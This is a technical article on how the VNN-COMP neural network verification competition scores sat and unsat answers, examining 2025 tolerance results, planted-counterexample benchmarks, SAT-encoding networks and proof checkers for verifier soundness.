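The organizers could easily add these two counts to the annual report. Someone choosing a verifier for a safety-critical network would worry far more about a tool with 5 refuted proofs than about one with 90 rejected counterexamples.

### How the software verification competition scores errors

The annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, scores the two kinds of error differently. Its tools analyze ordinary programs and answer "true" if a program satisfies its specification or "false" if it contains a violation, which correspond to unsat and sat. The 2026 edition used a scoring scheme published in 2024:

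| Answer | Correct | Incorrect | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| true (the property holds) | 2 | −32 | 94.1% |
| false (the property is violated) | 1 | −16 | 94.1% |

SV-COMP penalizes a missed violation twice as much as a false alarm, but it also awards twice as many points for a correct proof as for a correct violation. A tool therefore needs the same confidence for both answers, and the requirement is very close to VNN-COMP's 93.75%. SV-COMP gives more points for proofs because they are usually harder, while VNN-COMP gives 10 points for either answer, even if the proof took minutes and the counterexample took a tenth of a second.

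SV-COMP can also enforce its penalty for wrong proofs more reliably. Its organizers record the expected answer for each program before the competition, so a tool loses 32 points for a wrong "true" even if no other tool finds the violation. This means f, as defined above, is close to 100% for every task whose recorded answer is right. SV-COMP also asks for evidence for both "true" and "false" answers. A tool that answers "true" generally has to supply a correctness witness, a file of hints, such as loop invariants, that helps a separate program reconstruct the proof. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), these checking programs now get 5 minutes of processor time for each correctness witness, down from 15.

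VNN-COMP could copy the point values immediately, but doubling the penalty for a refuted unsat answer would not affect instances where nobody finds the counterexample.

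## The 2025 results under two tolerances

According to VNN-COMP's website, the organizers presented the 2025 results at a conference in July, and their report went online on 22 December. While preparing the report, they noticed that some counterexamples worked on only some machines, so they published two sets of results, one with zero tolerance and one with a tolerance of 0.000001.

Wu explained this to the participants on 19 November and gave them until the end of that week to request changes to the report. Wu wrote that the tolerance affected the ranking only by swapping fifth and sixth place. That is correct, but the scores of all seven tools also changed, and 433 answers went from correct to incorrect. The official ranking in the report by Kaulen and colleagues uses the zero-tolerance results.

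### Which answers changed

The main track, which the 2025 report calls the regular track, had 16 benchmarks. Every tool has the same number of correct sat answers in both sets of results, 5,558 in total. All the changes are among the unsat answers:

| Tool | Benchmark | Correct unsat answers, zero tolerance | Correct unsat answers, tolerance 0.000001 | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | safeNLP | 795 | 413 | 382 |
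| NNV | CIFAR-100 | 190 | 171 | 19 |
| CORA | SoundnessBench | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | SoundnessBench | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| PyRAT | MetaRoom | 97 | 95 | 2 |

CIFAR-100 has 200 instances, built from two networks that sort small images into 100 classes. MetaRoom has 100 instances, which test whether a network still recognizes an indoor object when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimeter.

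With the tolerance, more counterexamples count as valid, and each one makes every unsat answer on its instance incorrect. No answers from α,β-CROWN or nnenum changed.

The results on the other 12 benchmarks are identical in both sets, and so are those of the extended track, which holds the benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted for. Some counterexamples there may still have narrowly missed a constraint and failed at zero tolerance. Such a failure changes the published numbers only if another tool answered unsat for the same instance.

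### Near misses kept their points

Kaulen and colleagues say that the two sets differ in which counterexamples count as valid. Both sets contain the same number of correct sat answers, although the stricter one should contain fewer, because the written rules give a sat answer without a valid counterexample a 150-point penalty.

The CIFAR-100 results show why. At zero tolerance, NNV has 190 correct unsat answers and α,β-CROWN has 29 correct sat answers. That makes 219 answers on 200 instances, so both tools earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance, NNV loses 19 correct answers and the overlap disappears. Ladner and colleagues later described this double credit as possible "in principle", but it occurred on more than 400 instances in the zero-tolerance results.

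The organizers therefore seem to have sorted counterexamples into three groups:

| Counterexample | Points for the tool | Refutes unsat answers at zero tolerance? | Refutes unsat answers with the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| meets every constraint exactly | 10 | yes | yes |
| misses by at most 0.000001 | 10 | no | yes |
| misses by more, or is absent | −150 | no | no |

So the tolerance changed which counterexamples could count against other tools, but not which ones earned points. For 2026, the organizers adopted a rule similar to the one behind the zero-tolerance results.

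NeuralSAT's four penalties on CIFAR-100 appear in both sets and fit the last row. NNV answered unsat on the same four instances and kept its points at zero tolerance, so no tool had an exact counterexample for them. NeuralSAT must therefore have been penalized for answering sat, either with no counterexample or with one that missed by more than 0.000001.

This reading rests on the published counts. The organizers' scoring scripts should show directly whether it is right.

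If the organizers had applied the written rule literally, at zero tolerance, α,β-CROWN would have scored at most −50,320 points on safeNLP instead of 10,800. It solved all 1,080 instances, but at least 382 of its counterexamples failed the exact check, and each would have incurred a penalty.

### How NNV lost fifth place

At zero tolerance, NNV was the best tool on CIFAR-100. The tolerance turned its result negative:

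```
zero tolerance:       190 × 10            =  1900
tolerance 0.000001:   171 × 10 − 19 × 150 = -1140
```

NNV lost 160 points for each refuted answer, the 10 it had earned and a penalty of 150. Its benchmark score fell from 100 to the minimum of 0.

NNV's fall also raised the scores of every other tool on the benchmark, because the best total dropped from NNV's 1,900 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,290:

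| Tool | Points, zero tolerance | Points, with tolerance | Score, zero tolerance | Score, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1,900 | −1,140 | 100.0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,290 | 1,290 | 67.9 | 100.0 |
| PyRAT | 860 | 860 | 45.3 | 66.7 |
| NeuralSAT | 520 | 520 | 27.4 | 40.3 |
| CORA | 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

α,β-CROWN gained 32.1 points without a single change in its own answers. Across all 16 benchmarks, the overall scores changed as follows:

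| Tool | Zero tolerance | With tolerance | Change | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | +33.1 | 1 in both |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | −70.1 | 2 in both |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | −9.9 | 3 in both |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | −32.6 | 4 in both |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | −99.1 | 5, then 6 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | +0.5 | 6, then 5 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | −64.3 | 7 in both |

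With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN has the highest possible score, 100 on each of the 16 benchmarks.

NNV went from 56.1 points ahead of nnenum to 43.5 points behind. nnenum did not enter CIFAR-100. It gained its half point on MetaRoom, where PyRAT's two refuted answers reduced the best total from 1,000 points to 990, so nnenum's 510 points were worth 51.5% of the best total instead of 51.0%.

NNV would have fallen below nnenum even if only nine of the 19 counterexamples had counted, with 460 points on CIFAR-100 and an overall score of about 733. With eight, it would have stayed ahead.

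PyRAT's net change was small because it lost 31.3 points on MetaRoom, where its total fell from 1,000 points to 680, but gained 21.4 on CIFAR-100 through NNV's errors. NeuralSAT and CORA lost their entire scores on SoundnessBench, 84.0 and 36.0 points, and recovered a little on the other two benchmarks. SobolBox had by far the most changed answers, but it lost only its score of 64.4 on safeNLP, because its total of −54,170 points there also counts as 0.

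### Why so many counterexamples failed the exact check

Differences in the outputs between machines prompted the tolerance, but the safeNLP results suggest that they account for few of the changes.

α,β-CROWN found 647 violations on safeNLP, and PyRAT found the same 647. NeuralSAT missed only two of them, CORA three and nnenum eleven. On at least 366 of the 382 instances where SobolBox's answer changed, all five tools therefore submitted a counterexample. Every one of these counterexamples failed the exact check and passed with a tolerance of 0.000001.

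If the outputs were the cause, five tools with different search methods would all have stopped less than a millionth short of a violation on the same few hundred instances. This is plausible in a few cases, but the five tools submitted at least 1,894 of these counterexamples across all 382 instances.

The exact check also failed far too often for borderline cases to explain the failures. With the tolerance, SobolBox has 403 incorrect answers on safeNLP, but only 21 of them remain incorrect at zero tolerance. In the other 382 cases, about 95%, no tool had a counterexample that passed the exact check.

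The input constraints are a more likely cause. Before 2026, the tolerance also applied to them, and an input exactly on its bound can end up slightly outside it after conversion to float32. For values up to 1, this error is at most 0.00000003, which is well within a tolerance of 0.000001.

The error is small, but one input outside its range is enough to fail the exact check. Suppose each input on its bound independently has an even chance of being rounded outward. A counterexample with five such inputs then stays inside the allowed range with probability 1/32, or about 3%. safeNLP has 30 inputs, and a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072. A gradient attack typically pushes many of an image's inputs to their bounds, so almost any counterexample it finds would fail, however clearly the network misclassifies the image.

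The 2026 results fit this explanation. NeuralSAT and nnenum had no penalties on safeNLP in 2025 and received their 140 penalties there in 2026, after the organizers had removed the input tolerance. α,β-CROWN had none in either year, so if the explanation is right, either its developers must have changed how it writes inputs or the organizers changed how the checker reads them.

The scripts could also make another comparison that almost no counterexample passes at zero tolerance, such as checking the tool's reported outputs against those of ONNX Runtime. Under the rules, this would be a mistake in the scripts. In either case, we could learn little from the difference between the two sets about how often the outputs depend on the machine.

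### Which results are more accurate

For 431 of the 433 changed answers, there are reasons other than the disputed counterexamples to think that the unsat answer was wrong.

The clearest cases are the 30 on SoundnessBench, where every property is violated by design, so an unsat answer is always wrong. At zero tolerance, NeuralSAT and CORA earned 300 points for such answers. The counterexamples that refuted NeuralSAT's 12 answers all came from α,β-CROWN, whose team also designed the benchmark. This gave the team an advantage in finding counterexamples, but the unsat answers would be wrong even if no tool had found one.

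The 382 answers on safeNLP came from SobolBox, which is not sound. With the tolerance, 48% of the 795 unsat answers that had earned it points there were wrong. The 2026 results on the same benchmark support the higher count of violations. That year, α,β-CROWN found violations on 61% of the instances, with inputs that met their constraints exactly. It had found violations on 60% in 2025. If all 795 of SobolBox's unsat answers had been right, at most 26% of the 2025 instances could have been violated.

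NNV's 19 answers on CIFAR-100 probably did not come from proofs either. The tool took between 75 and 80 seconds for each of its 190 unsat answers, while α,β-CROWN proved some of the same properties in about 10 seconds and reached no answer on many others. The nearly constant time suggests that NNV used a fixed number of samples. NNV has a sampling mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses sampled outputs to estimate a range that contains the true output with a chosen probability. Its developers say this mode gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues do not report which mode NNV used on each benchmark.

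The CIFAR-100 designers also deliberately kept some images for which they had already found counterexamples, about 18% of the total, or about 36 in a set of 200 instances. NNV answered unsat on all but ten instances, so about 26 of its answers were probably wrong, more than the 19 that the tolerance exposed. Even 19 errors in 190 answers is a 10% error rate, well above the 1 in 16 (6.25%) at which a tool stops gaining points on average.

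Under zero tolerance, which the official ranking uses, first place on CIFAR-100 therefore went to what was probably a sampling method, ahead of tools that had to prove each property. The results with the tolerance seem more accurate for these three benchmarks.

### PyRAT's two answers on MetaRoom

The remaining two answers are harder to judge. In 2025 PyRAT ran on the machine type without a GPU, and its developers say its proofs account for floating-point rounding on such machines. If so, a rounding error in PyRAT's own calculations should not have produced a false proof.

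α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA disagreed with it. PyRAT answered all 100 instances, 97 with unsat and 3 with sat. The other three tools each found five violations, and since the tolerance made only two of PyRAT's answers incorrect, the two additional violations must be on the same two instances for all three tools. A single borderline counterexample could be an accident of rounding, but three for each instance are less likely to be.

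The tolerance could still have created these violations by widening the input ranges. If changing any of MetaRoom's 5,376 inputs changes the difference between two class scores by an equal amount, a tolerance of 0.000001 on every input could shift that difference by about 0.005. A property that holds by a smaller margin could then appear to be violated.

The way MetaRoom defines its pixel ranges would also explain why good counterexamples fail the exact check. Each pixel's bounds are the lowest and highest values it took while the camera moved slightly. Many pixels probably did not change, so their two bounds would then be equal, and a tool that stores such a pixel in float32 can easily miss the only allowed value.

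The published tables do not show how far any counterexample missed a constraint, or whether it missed on the inputs or the outputs. Anyone with the counterexample files could find out with a procedure like this one:

```
for each counterexample that fails only at zero tolerance:
    input_miss  = largest distance of an input from its allowed range
    output_miss = amount by which the replayed output falls short
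    x = the submitted input, with each value moved into its range
    limits = lower and upper limits of the network's outputs on x
    if all outputs within the limits are violations:
        the property is violated
    otherwise:
        this counterexample does not settle the question
```

The procedure has to store x with enough digits to represent the bounds in the specification, and compute the limits with the interval evaluation described earlier. If the property is violated, PyRAT's answer was wrong for the network as a function on the real numbers, and the penalty it received under the tolerance was correct. If both counterexamples from each of the three tools fail this test, PyRAT may have lost 31.3 points for two correct proofs. It would have kept third place in either case.

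PyRAT's claim is about the network in floating-point arithmetic, so its developers could argue that a violation in exact arithmetic does not refute it. They would have to show that no float32 input within the allowed range leads to a violation. If a pixel is fixed at a value that float32 cannot represent, the range contains no float32 inputs, and the property would hold only because there is nothing to check. A user of the network would be unlikely to accept that as proof of robustness.

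### Responses from the teams

Wu asked the participants for thoughts and questions, but the public archive of *vnn-list*, the mailing list where Wu posted the message, contains no reply, and its index shows no later discussion of the tolerance. The next two entries are the release of VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025 and the call for participation in the 2026 competition. The teams may have responded privately or at the meetings where the organizers discussed the new rules.

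Several of them could also comment more directly, in the 2025 report itself. Members of the NNV and nnenum teams, whose places depended on the tolerance, helped write it, as did members of the NeuralSAT and CORA teams. None of the three PyRAT developers is listed as an author, although the report says that the tool developers took part in its preparation and review.

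## Checking answers that no counterexample contradicts

The disputed answers of 2025 were discovered because some tool had found a counterexample. For most unsat answers, no tool submits a counterexample, and the organizers then award 10 points whether the answer is right or wrong. The largest such case in 2026 was the vision transformer benchmark, vit_2023.

### The vision transformer benchmark

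The benchmark has two small transformers that sort photographs into 10 classes, and 200 instances with a time limit of 100 seconds each. ACT, which came tenth overall, answered unsat on all 200. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT took the top score:

| Tool | Unsat answers | Score | Score if ACT had not entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100.0 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 | 90.2 |
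| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 | 56.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 | 51.2 |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0 | 16.3 |

α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs support the same number of ACT's answers, which leaves at most 77 that no other tool reached. Five valid counterexamples among those 77 would have reduced ACT's total from 2,000 points to 1,200, below α,β-CROWN's 1,230.

Such counterexamples would be hard to find because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, had removed the images on which a strong gradient attack succeeded. It had also removed those that a basic bounding method could easily verify. The team warns in its benchmark description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers.

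This doesn't show that ACT's answers are wrong. Most of the remaining properties may well hold, and for those unsat is the right answer even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. But ACT's results on other image benchmarks make a perfect score surprising. It proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it entered TinyImageNet but solved no instances.

The same benchmark has a precedent from 2023, when Marabou reported that every property in it holds and no participant could falsify any of them. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), those results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

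SobolBox's developer calls its unsat answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the tool earned 10 points for each of 204 such answers, the same as for a proof. Of these, 195 were on four benchmarks where other tools solved every instance, so they are probably right. The other nine were on the image generation benchmark, where no other tool proved more than eight properties, so α,β-CROWN did not prove at least one of the nine.

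### Planting counterexamples

One way to test unsat answers is to build networks whose violations are known in advance. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small two-class networks for this purpose, using random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. For each network, they planted a counterexample for each of 10 inputs and included 10 other inputs without a planted one, so that developers could not assume every property is violated.

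A planted counterexample lies near a corner of the allowed range. If each input value may change by up to ε, the planted point differs from the original input by between 0.98ε and ε in every value. The network is then trained to misclassify this point while classifying almost everything around it correctly.

The training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first applies to the planted points:

```
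loss = max(0, score of the right class − score of the wrong class + 0.01)
```

If the right class scores 0.30 and the wrong class 0.25, the loss is 0.06. It reaches 0 once the wrong class is ahead by 0.01, so training does not increase the margin further. A more common loss would keep increasing it, which would make the violation easier for a gradient attack to find.

The second loss comes from adversarial training. In each of 5,000 rounds, a gradient attack searches for misclassified inputs near every training example, and the network learns to classify them correctly. Training on the newest attacks tends to undo what the network learned from earlier ones, so the method keeps the last 300 rounds of attacks and trains on all of them.

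Both techniques matter. Zhou and colleagues trained one type of network in four settings, five times each, and counted how many of the 10 planted points stayed hidden on average:

| Training | Hidden counterexamples out of 10 |
|---|---|
| both techniques | 5.8 to 10.0 |
| without the limit on the margin | 0 to 1.2 |
| attacks from the last 10 rounds only | 0 |
| attacks from the latest round only | 0 |

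After training, the networks were attacked again from 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps each, and with a second collection of attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived.

The violating regions are tiny. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026. A cube that extends this far in every direction would fill about 10^-82 of the allowed range, so random sampling has almost no chance of hitting it.

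These counterexamples should still pass when the competition replays them. A margin of 0.01 is 100 times the 2026 tolerance and far larger than ordinary float32 errors. The distance of 0.00026 is also thousands of times larger than the change from converting an input to float32. The competition uses a separate set of networks inspired by this work, for which Ladner and colleagues do not give the margins.

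### What the planted counterexamples revealed

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 instances, including two versions of Marabou. Three of the verifiers claimed to have proved properties that are false:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | 7 or 10 of 10, depending on the splitting method |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | 4 or 10 of 10, depending on the splitting method |
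| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | – | none |
| PyRAT | – | none |

The table counts only the network settings in which a false proof occurred. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling incorrectly. An average pooling layer slides a window over the image and outputs the mean of the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that neighboring windows never overlap. When they did overlap, it computed bounds for a different layer and gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, although its developers suspect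 the connection to part of Gurobi.

The shared bug also shows that agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share code. Two verifiers with different search methods gave the same wrong answer because both relied on the auto_LiRPA library. SuperSimple uses it too, so a majority of three tools could depend on the same code.

A clean result on planted counterexamples proves less than a false proof does. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug had to be before it produced a false proof on four of the networks:

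| Added bug | Size at which the first false proof appeared |
|---|---|
| shrink the input range and the intermediate bounds | 26% to 50% |
| randomly discard new subproblems | 38% to 45% |

Shrinking the input range by slightly more than 2% excludes the planted point. The verifiers probably gave no false proofs at that size because they could not finish the rest of the proof within the time limit. They often failed on the ordinary inputs too. A planted counterexample can expose a bug only if the verifier reaches an answer of unsat, so this test is much better at finding large errors than small ones such as rounding.

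SoundnessBench also tests only the kinds of layer its networks contain. The competition's version has no transformers, so even a perfect result from ACT, which did not enter the benchmark in 2026, would have been little evidence that its transformer answers were correct. The original collection has two transformers, with 20 planted counterexamples. ACT's competition code is public, so running it on those 20 instances would be a quick test of its vit_2023 results.

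Planted counterexamples also become easier to find as attacks improve. On the 60 instances in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN submitted 45 valid counterexamples and Vibecheck, from a different team, submitted 39. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating the training with any new attack that finds the planted counterexamples.

### Turning logical formulas into networks

The SAT ReLU benchmark has a known answer for every instance, including those where the property holds. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random formula with between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables. Each clause in a formula joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", and a solution must make every clause true. Half of the formulas have a solution, which corresponds to a violation of the property. The other half have none, so the property holds.

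A network for v variables and c clauses has one hidden layer with c + 2v units and two outputs. The specification counts an input as a violation if y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. Ladner and colleagues give these sizes but not the weights. The following weights are a reconstruction that fits the sizes, for a formula with the two clauses "A or B or not C" and "not A or B or C":

```
h1 = ReLU(C − A − B)       # 1 if the first clause is false
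h2 = ReLU(A − B − C)       # 1 if the second clause is false
y1 = 1 − h1 − h2

y2 = ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1)
   + ReLU(B) − ReLU(2B − 1)
   + ReLU(C) − ReLU(2C − 1)
```

The first output is 1 when both clauses are true. The second is 0 when every variable is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. It is needed because a verifier may try any value between 0 and 1, and halfway values can satisfy the first output without solving the formula:

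| A, B, C | y1 | y2 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | CORRECT |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | INCORRECT |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | INCORRECT |
| 0, 0.9999999, 0 | 1 | 0.0000001 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE |

As shown in the discussion of margins, y2 must be exactly 0 in a valid counterexample. With these weights, y1 can't exceed 1, so it must be exactly 1 to meet its threshold. Neither constraint leaves room for rounding error. This isn't a problem if the tool submits exact zeros and ones, because all the numbers in the network are then small whole numbers, which float32 adds without error in any order.

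A tool that submits values slightly off 0 or 1 relies on the tolerance to have its answer accepted, and the errors add up across variables. If each of 100 variables is off by 0.00001, an error Gurobi accepts by default for integer variables, y2 is 0.001. That is ten times the 2026 tolerance, so the tool loses 150 points even if its solution to the formula is right. Similar errors may explain SuperSimple's 14 penalties on this benchmark, since a gradient search can easily end near 0 or 1 without reaching it.

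When the formula has no solution, no tolerance near 0.0001 could produce a false violation. Rounding each variable of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point where at least one clause is false. That clause's hidden unit is at least 1 minus the total amount by which rounding moved its three variables, and y2 is at least that same total. The shortfall in y1 and the excess in y2 therefore add up to at least 1, so every input misses one of the two constraints by at least 0.5.

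In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave 50 correct sat and 50 correct unsat answers. This is good evidence of how they handle small ReLU networks, but the benchmark has no convolutions, pooling or attention.

### Known answers as ground truth

Even when the correct answer is known, the organizers have so far counted an unsat answer as wrong only if a counterexample contradicts it. As a result, tools earned points in 2025 for unsat answers on SoundnessBench, although Kaulen and colleagues say every property in that year's set was violated. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers as ground truth in future editions.

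In the scoring procedure described earlier, this would change one line:

```
refuted = some tool's counterexample is CORRECT
          or the known answer is sat
```

A tool would then lose 150 points for a wrong unsat answer even if nobody found the counterexample. This would remove the advantage of guessing on hard instances. The organizers would have to keep the answers secret, and ideally the benchmark's designer would not also enter a tool.

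The main limitation is coverage, since SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench together had only 160 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 main track, less than 5%. The organizers could add to these with little effort by keeping every valid counterexample from earlier years, because a counterexample stays valid as long as the network and specification don't change. They could also search longer for counterexamples after the competition on instances where only one tool answered unsat, though neither measure can confirm that a property holds.

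### What a proof of an unsat answer contains

Confirming an unsat answer requires a proof that another program can check, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal for the competition. The basic step is to combine constraints until they contradict each other. Take the version of the toy network with Y_1 = X_1 − 0.1, where the property holds. A violation by class 1 would have to satisfy three inequalities, and adding them gives an impossible result:

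```
  X_0          >=   0.4     # lower limit of the first pixel
       − X_1   >=  −0.4     # upper limit of the second pixel
− X_0  + X_1   >=   0.1     # class 1 scores at least as high as class 0
---------------------------
  0            >=   0.1
```

The proof only has to list how many times to use each inequality, here once each. This list is called a proof vector. A checker multiplies each inequality by its number, adds the results and checks the sum, regardless of how the verifier found the numbers.

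ReLU units make proofs longer because each one behaves differently when it is on and when it is off. The verifier splits the problem into a tree of cases, and the proof needs a vector for each leaf. The number of leaves can double with every unit. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* introduced this kind of proof for the verifier Marabou. If a rounding error led Marabou to a wrong unsat answer, the proof check fails at one of the leaves and the user gets a warning.

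Proofs can also contain intermediate results, such as a tighter bound on one unit, each with its own proof vector. Many of these results are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues removed them, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

### The arithmetic of the checkers

A checker's own rounding matters when the contradiction is small. If the sum above were 0 ≥ 0.0000001 instead of 0 ≥ 0.1, a rounding error could create or hide the contradiction. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that the checker is part of Marabou's own C++ code.

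*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate checker that calculates with unlimited precision. The checker is written in Imandra, a programming language with built-in tools for proving programs correct. Exact arithmetic is slower, so the checker offers several modes that trade reliability for speed.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer take another approach in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). Their proofs contain no vectors, only the list of cases. A short proof might look like this:

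```
unit 4 off
unit 4 on,  unit 2 off
unit 4 on,  unit 2 on,  unit 1 off
unit 4 on,  unit 2 on,  unit 1 on
```

The checker first confirms that the cases cover every possibility. It then uses Gurobi to show that each case contains no violation. Several verifiers can produce a list of these cases with little extra work, since they already split on units. The checker has only about 800 lines of code.

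However, the checker has to solve each case again, and it relies on Gurobi, whose results are subject to rounding and tolerances. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi, so a Gurobi error could affect both the original answer and its check. The paper suggests using several solvers to guard against this.

| Checker | Contents of the proof | Work for each case | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's built-in checker | cases and proof vectors | add inequalities | floating point |
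| Imandra checker | cases and proof vectors | add inequalities | exact |
| Checker by Duong and colleagues | cases only | solve again with Gurobi | floating point |

Like any proof in exact arithmetic, a proof that passes the Imandra checker does not rule out a violation caused by rounding in float32.

### The cost of requiring proofs

Duong and colleagues tested their checker on 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. They allowed 1,000 seconds to verify each property, write the proof and check it. NeuralSAT with the new checker finished 363 of the 400, while Marabou with its own checker finished 70. Part of this gap exists because NeuralSAT is the faster verifier. In a more direct comparison on 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 with Marabou's.

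The amount of work depends on how the verifier splits the problem. Half of α,β-CROWN's proofs had more than 180 cases, compared with 36 for NeuralSAT, but α,β-CROWN's cases were usually simpler. Most proofs in the experiments had fewer than 2,000 cases, but the largest had more than 10,000.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that a verifier has to turn off some of its optimizations when it writes proofs, because they have no matching proof step. The paper proposes first merging similar units to form a smaller network. The proof then has two parts, one showing that the smaller network has no violation and one showing that its possible outputs include all those of the original. The verifier would write a proof only after reaching an unsat answer, to avoid wasted work. Two of the competition's organizers,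 Tobias Ladner and Haoze Wu, co-wrote the paper, which leaves the implementation and measurements to later work.

The organizers could phase in a proof requirement, beginning with a random sample of unsat answers or with those that only one tool gave, and allow extra time for writing the proofs. Fully connected and simple convolutional ReLU networks would be sensible first choices, because the checker by Duong and colleagues handles both. As of 2025 it did not support residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, or the softmax operation in transformers. It therefore could not have checked any of ACT's 200 answers on vit_2023.
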